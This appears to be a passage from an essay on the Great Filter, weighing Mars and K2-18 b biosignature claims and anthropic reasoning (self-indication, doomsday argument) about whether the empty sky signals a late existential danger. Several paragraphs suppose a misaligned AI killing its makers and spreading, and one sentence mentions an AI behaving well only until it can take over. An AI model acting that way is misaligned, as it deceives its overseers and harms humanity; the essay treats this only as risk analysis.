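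These are reasonable doubts about a future of millions of years, which was Thorstad's concern. A civilization must reduce its risk almost to zero and keep it there to last that long, but it only has to survive until it spreads to be seen from other stars. If a risk of 20 percent per century never fell, the average civilization would last about 450 years, but more than 100 million out of a billion civilizations would still exist after 1,000 years.

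## Whether the empty sky should change our estimate of these dangers

So far the estimates of danger have come from how AI and nanotechnology work and how people might use them. The empty sky could be a second source of evidence. If many civilizations reached our stage and almost none spread into space, humanity will probably fail too, even if its technologies look safe. But if nobody else got this far, there are no failures to learn from. The four views disagree about which of these two histories we should infer from the empty sky.

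### Why life on Mars would be bad news

Bostrom hoped that Mars would be sterile. If life had started there independently, it would have started twice in one planetary system, so it must have started millions of times across the Galaxy. The filter would then have to be a later step, perhaps one that humanity has yet to reach. Fossil bacteria would rule out only the origin of life as the main obstacle, but the skeleton of something like a small mammal would rule out nearly every step before intelligence. Bostrom wrote that such a find would be "by far the worst news ever printed on a newspaper cover".

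The argument requires that life on Mars began independently of life on Earth. Asteroid impacts have thrown pieces of Mars as far as Earth, and microbes might have survived the journey inside them. If Martian microbes used our genetic code, they would probably be our relatives, and we would learn only that life can travel between neighbouring planets.

*Late Great Filter Is Not Bad News*, a LessWrong post, objects that a universe with a late filter contains more life than one with an early filter, so we should prefer it. Hanson agreed in a comment that late filters are better from a "God-view", but pointed out that we already know we have passed the earlier steps, so learning that the biggest filter is still ahead is discouraging. His reply is sufficient here because the question is what will happen to humanity, not which universe is better.

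### The signs reported in 2025 and 2026

In July 2024, NASA's Perseverance rover drilled a sample from Cheyava Falls, a mudstone in a dry river valley on Mars. The rock has pale spots with dark rims. Exame's *Nasa encontra possível pista de vida em Marte* (2026) explains that microbes can cause similar marks on Earth, but that chemistry without life might also produce them. Scientists therefore call them a potential biosignature.

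In 2026 researchers reported that the carbon in the same rock forms large, complex networks. Such carbon can come from living things, reactions between rock and water, or meteorites. Kyle Uckert, who co-led the study, said the finding does not "push the needle any further towards biotic or abiotic origins" (Geo News, *Nasa rover takes a closer look at organic carbon on Mars*, 2026).

Laboratories on Earth would be much more likely to settle the question, but NASA has no concrete plan to fetch the sample. Antena 3's *NASA crede că are deja o dovadă cu bioamprentă* reports that the agency gave up its original plan after the estimated cost reached about $11 billion and the return date slipped to 2040. China plans to launch a mission in 2028 to bring back its own Martian samples around 2031.

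The other candidate is K2-18 b, a planet 124 light years away and about 2.6 times as wide as Earth. In April 2025, a team led by Nikku Madhusudhan at Cambridge reported signs of dimethyl sulfide or a related gas in its atmosphere. On Earth, most dimethyl sulfide comes from marine life. The signal reached three sigma, meaning noise alone would produce one that strong about 0.3 percent of the time. Bostrom's argument rests on the premise that life is very common in the Galaxy, and Madhusudhan said this would have to be true if the link with life were confirmed, according to RSE Magazine's *Des scientifiques détectent des preuves de vie sur une planète éloignée*.

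Other astronomers soon found weaknesses in the evidence:

- **Other gases fit as well.** Luis Welbanks and his co-authors tried more than 90 other models, and almost all of them matched the data at least as well, according to Universe Today's *How the Evidence for Alien Life on K2-18 b Evaporated*.
- **The result depends on how astronomers process the data.** In *K2-18b Does Not Meet The Standards of Evidence For Life* (2025), 87.5 percent of the analyses that used the preferred processing method did not favour either gas.
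- **New observations did not strengthen the signal.** *A water-rich interior in the temperate sub-Neptune K2-18 b revealed by JWST* (2025) added four observations of the planet crossing its star and found only marginal signs of dimethyl sulfide.

In *A Homogeneous Survey of JWST MIRI Transmission Spectra of 10 Exoplanets* (2026), 19 molecules passed the threshold in one version of the data, and 11 of them scored higher than dimethyl sulfide. Even if astronomers confirm that dimethyl sulfide is present, they will still have to show that life made it.

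Life on K2-18 b would be stronger evidence than life on Mars, because K2-18 b is too far away for microbes to have travelled easily between there and Earth. For now, neither case is a good reason to change our estimate of where the Great Filter lies.

### Why the conclusion depends on the starting assumptions

In *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity* (2015), Verendel and Häggström tested Bostrom's argument with probability theory. They wrote the expected number of civilizations visible across the observable universe as

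$$N \times p \times q = N \times r \times s \times q$$

N is the number of planets that could support life, perhaps $10^{22}$. The chance that a given planet produces a civilization like ours is p, and q is the chance that such a civilization becomes a visible supercivilization. p is the product of r, the chance that simple life starts, and s, the chance that simple life leads to a civilization like ours. Because we see no supercivilizations, Npq is probably not much more than 1, so pq must be tiny.

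The effect of a discovery depends on the prior, which is the probability we give to each set of values before we look. In a simplified version of their calculation, r, s and q are independent, and each is equally likely to be one in ten (easy) or one in $10^{25}$ (hard). This gives eight combinations. If all three steps are easy, we should see $10^{19}$ supercivilizations, so the empty sky rules that combination out. In each of the other seven, we should expect far fewer than one.

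| What we have observed | Combinations left | Chance that q is easy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 8 | 50% |
| An empty sky | 7 | 43% |
| An empty sky, and simple life on another planet | 3 | 33% |
| An empty sky, and another civilization like ours | 1 | Almost zero |

Finding simple life makes it almost certain that r is easy, so the obstacle must be s, q or both. Bostrom's conclusion is right under this prior, though finding simple life lowers the chance that q is easy by only ten percentage points. Verendel and Häggström likewise found that discovering life elsewhere would be bad news under both independent priors they tried.

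Suppose instead that r, s and q are always equal, because some universes favour complexity at every level and others are barren. Each is one in $10^8$ in the favourable kind and one in $10^{20}$ in the barren kind. We would expect an empty sky in either kind, so with even odds the average value of q is about one in 200 million. Simple life is a trillion times as likely to turn up on a given planet in the favourable kind. If we found some, we could be almost certain that we lived in that kind, and the discovery would be good news because the average value of q would double to one in 100 million.

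But it would not be very good news. If all three probabilities are equal and there are $10^{22}$ planets, the empty sky limits each to about one in 20 million. Verendel and Häggström thought this prior was a bit too extreme, but they showed that life elsewhere can also be good news under a less rigid prior that allows every combination of the three probabilities.

A link between r and s is plausible, since both depend on chemistry and on how long planets stay habitable. There is less reason to expect q to rise and fall with them, because it depends on weapons, politics and spaceflight. If only r and s are linked, finding life elsewhere would be even worse news than in the first example, because it would suggest that both early steps are easy and leave only q to explain the empty sky. Bostrom's argument therefore seems more plausible than its opposite, but nobody has measured any of these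 links.

### Two ways to reason from your own existence

Verendel and Häggström left out one fact, which is that we exist. They noted that whether to count it depends on a choice between two principles:

- The **self-sampling assumption** tells you to reason as if you were a random pick from all the observers who actually exist.
- The **self-indication assumption** tells you to treat your existence as evidence that there are many observers. If one theory implies ten times as many people in your situation as another, it becomes ten times as likely.

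Suppose someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she creates 10 people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, she creates 1,000 people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You wake up in one of the rooms, knowing all this, and then see your room is number 7.

| | Odds of heads to tails, self-sampling | Odds of heads to tails, self-indication |
|---|---|---|
| Before you see the number | 1 to 1 | 1 to 100 |
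| After you see the number 7 | 100 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

With self-sampling, waking up is no evidence about the coin, since somebody wakes up in either case. Learning that you are in room 7 strongly favours heads, because a random person has a one in ten chance of being in that room after heads and only one in a thousand after tails. With self-indication, waking up favours tails by 100 to 1, and learning the room number then cancels this exactly.

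### The doomsday argument

Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie applied self-sampling to the order in which people are born. About 100 billion people have lived so far. If 200 billion people will ever live, we are in the middle. If 200 trillion will, we are among the first two-thousandth, which would be a surprising coincidence. Someone who began with even odds between the two totals should now favour the smaller by 1,000 to 1.

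The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published a version in 1993 that uses time instead of births. He reasoned that there is a 95 percent chance that we are in the middle 95 percent of our species' history. If humans have existed for 200,000 years, they will probably last at least another 5,100 years and at most another 7.8 million. Even the lower figure would leave enough time to settle other planets, so Gott's version offers little support for a late filter.

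Critics object that the result depends on whom we count as an observer, since including earlier hominids or intelligent machines changes our place in the order. *Noonday argument* objects that such reasoning leads to solipsism, the belief that only you exist, because it penalizes theories for containing more observers. Self-indication avoids the doomsday argument the same way it cancels the effect of the room number, and Hanson had adopted it partly for this reason.

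### Grace's argument for a late filter

In *SIA doomsday* (March 2010), Katja Grace showed that self-indication leads to a different kind of doom. She compared three possible worlds that differ in when the filter comes. Each has three planets, only one of which gets past the filter. If the filter comes before life or before intelligence, one planet reaches our stage. If it comes later, all three do.

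| Where the filter lies | Planets that reach our stage | Chance at first | Chance with self-indication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before life | 1 | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| Before intelligence | 1 | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| Before a civilization spreads | 3 | 1/3 | 3/5 |

With more planets, the effect is far stronger. In general,

$$\frac{P(\text{late})}{P(\text{early})}\ \text{afterwards} = \frac{P(\text{late})}{P(\text{early})}\ \text{before} \times \frac{n_{\text{late}}}{n_{\text{early}}}$$

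where each n is the number of civilizations that reach our stage if the filter is late or early. Suppose that a late filter would allow a billion civilizations to reach our stage and an early one would allow only one. Someone who thought a late filter a million times less likely than an early one would have to conclude that it was a thousand times more likely.

Self-indication cancels the doomsday argument but not the argument from the empty sky. The same 100 billion people have already been born whether humanity's future is short or long, so under self-indication our existence now is not evidence for either. Self-indication does favour a late filter, because more civilizations would then have reached our stage.

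The argument led Hanson to drastically increase his estimate of existential risk, and he wrote in *Very Bad News* that he was now far more eager to improve humanity's refuges. *Beware future filters*, which he published that November, warns that even a small share of the filter would be serious if it is still ahead of us. If the whole filter is 22 powers of ten, as he had estimated earlier, a tenth of it is 2.2 powers, which leaves humanity about one chance in 160 of getting through it.

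In her thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*, Grace (2010) tested three principles of anthropic reasoning, at most one of which can be correct. All three implied that extinction is more likely than we would otherwise think, although one of them, self-sampling, gave different results for some parameters.

### Why self-indication counts against an AI that expands

As a corollary, Grace later argued that self-indication makes a superintelligence unlikely to spread from Earth. If one did, the whole filter would lie in our past, and very few civilizations could have reached our stage.

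Suppose we consider three futures equally likely. In the first, humanity spreads through space. In the second, a misaligned AI kills us and spreads instead. Both imply that only one civilization has reached our stage. In the third, almost every civilization ends without leaving anything that spreads, so a billion have reached our stage. Under self-indication, the third future is a billion times as likely as each of the others.

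The first two futures lose probability by the same factor, so the argument gives us no reason to think that humanity is more likely than a misaligned AI to spread. *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse*, another LessWrong post, overlooks this when it concludes from the absence of visible AI takeovers elsewhere that we have little reason to worry about one here. One reader replied that we should also see civilizations that survived AI, and we don't.

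Self-indication shifts probability from the two expanding futures to endings in which nothing spreads into space, such as ecophagy, a nanotechnological war with no survivors, or an AI that breaks down after it kills its makers. It doesn't favour nanotechnology over the other endings, and it also raises the probability of harmless explanations, such as a practical limit on interstellar travel or a universal preference for staying at home. Whether replicators are more likely than any of these still depends on the chemistry and on how well defences work.

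Self-indication raises the probability only of theories in which nanotechnology stops nearly all civilizations from spreading into space, not of every theory in which it is dangerous. A person can therefore accept Grace's argument and still have no special reason to fear nanotechnology, if she thinks many civilizations would survive it.

Self-sampling gives no clear answer about AI, because the result depends on whether the AI's minds count as observers. If they do, our early position would be very surprising in a future filled with them, so we should not expect that future. If they don't, a takeover that soon ends humanity fits the doomsday argument well.

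### Objections to self-indication

Bostrom's best-known objection to self-indication concerns two theories of physics that are otherwise equally supported by the evidence, but one implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. A philosopher who accepts self-indication would be almost certain of the theory with more observers before anyone had done the experiment to decide between them. Many people find this absurd. Supporters can reply that the alternatives have strange consequences too, including the doomsday argument.

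The principle is also hard to apply if the universe is infinite. Every theory about where the filter lies then implies infinitely many civilizations at our stage, so we can't compare the theories by counting them.

*The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* raises another difficulty for Grace's conclusion. An advanced civilization might be able to run enormous numbers of simulated people with experiences like ours. Self-indication would then favour theories in which most people like us are simulated, and in those theories some civilization must have survived long enough to build the computers. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on self-indication, because the principle may favour simulation even more strongly than it favours a late filter.

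*SIA won't doom you* objects that arguments about the filter depend on time, which Grace left out of the first version of the argument. Many civilizations might have reached our stage only recently. They could all be about to spread, and we would not have seen them yet. Self-indication favours this possibility as much as it favours a late filter. But the possibility requires that something, such as the gamma-ray bursts Ćirković mentioned, delayed civilizations on much older planets until now.

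### How much the silence adds without it

If we reject self-indication, the empty sky should change our estimate of these dangers much less. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord did not consider it a reason for pessimism, since their own ranges already gave a 38 percent chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

Suppose that, before looking at the sky, we give a 10 percent chance to a late filter that stops practically every civilization. If it exists, the sky is bound to look empty. If it doesn't, the sky still has about a 38 percent chance of looking empty. After we look,

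$$P(\text{late filter}) = \frac{0.10}{0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.38} \approx 0.23$$

The probability of a late filter rises from 10 to 23 percent, so the silence gives some ground for pessimism but comes nowhere near making a late filter certain. Self-indication would lead to a very different answer, because it almost eliminates theories in which life is extremely rare. The disagreement about our future is therefore largely about whether to accept self-indication, which astronomical observations cannot resolve.

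### A filter needs a cause

Stuart Armstrong argues in *The Great Filter isn't magic either* that civilizations can't fail simply because a filter exists. Something has to destroy them, and we can examine the candidates directly. For nuclear war to be the filter, it would have to be about 99.999 percent likely to end a civilization, and each year without a nuclear war makes such a high figure less believable.

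Direct evidence of this kind can overcome very long odds. If an observation is twice as likely when there is no late filter as when there is one, it halves the odds in favour of a late filter. Twenty independent observations of that strength reduce the odds by a factor of about a million. One such observation might be that AI developers kept control of several generations of increasingly capable systems. Another might be that defenders easily contained the first dangerous nanotechnological replicator. The observations would have to be independent, and an AI system that behaved well only until it could take over would produce misleading ones.

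Armstrong also argued that a study can raise the estimated risk of a disaster while making that disaster less likely to be the filter, or do the reverse. Suppose our best estimate is a 10 percent chance that nuclear war destroys civilization. A thorough study that raised the estimate to 20 percent would make nuclear war less likely to be the filter, because a filter must be nearly certain to destroy a civilization and the study would make it unlikely that the true risk is that high. A study that lowered the estimate to 5 percent by finding large mistakes in earlier work could make nuclear war more likely to be the filter, because more mistakes might remain.

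By this reasoning, someone who fears a late filter should worry most about dangers we understand poorly. Armstrong's example was biotechnology, which he contrasted with asteroids, whose risk we know well. Molecular nanotechnology fits his description even better, since nobody knows whether a free-living artificial replicator is possible. But while our ignorance means the probability of such a danger could be high, it isn't evidence that it is.

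### Why a common precaution would not be enough

Garrett recommended that humanity regulate AI and settle other planets. In *Future Filter Fatalism* (2012), Carl Shulman explains why such advice may be worth little if the filter is late. He compares our position to the story of a man who meets Death in Damascus and flees to Aleppo, where Death had already planned to find him. If almost every civilization fails, almost every plan that civilizations adopt must fail. Our adopting a plan is therefore evidence that it won't work, unless hardly any other civilizations adopt one as good.

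In numbers, the share of adopters that survive can't be larger than the share of all civilizations that survive, divided by the share that adopt the plan:

$$P(\text{survive} \mid \text{plan}) \le \frac{P(\text{survive})}{P(\text{plan})}$$

If one civilization in a billion survives and one in a hundred agrees on strict limits on AI, at most one in ten million of those that agree survives. Merely knowing about the Great Filter does not protect a civilization either, since many civilizations would have noticed an empty sky.

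Armstrong replies that few powerful people take the filter seriously, so a civilization that acted on it might be unusual. We would also learn something if they proved very hard to persuade. And if a precaution clearly worked, that would be a reason to doubt that a late filter exists, rather than to expect a hidden flaw in the precaution.

Shulman's argument is no reason to give up on precautions. Hardly anything we do will make a difference if a late filter destroys all but one civilization in a billion, but if there is no such filter, limits on AI or a ban on free-living replicators could decide whether humanity survives. On the earlier figures, there is still a 77 percent chance that no such filter exists, so the value of a precaution depends mainly on how well it would work in that case.
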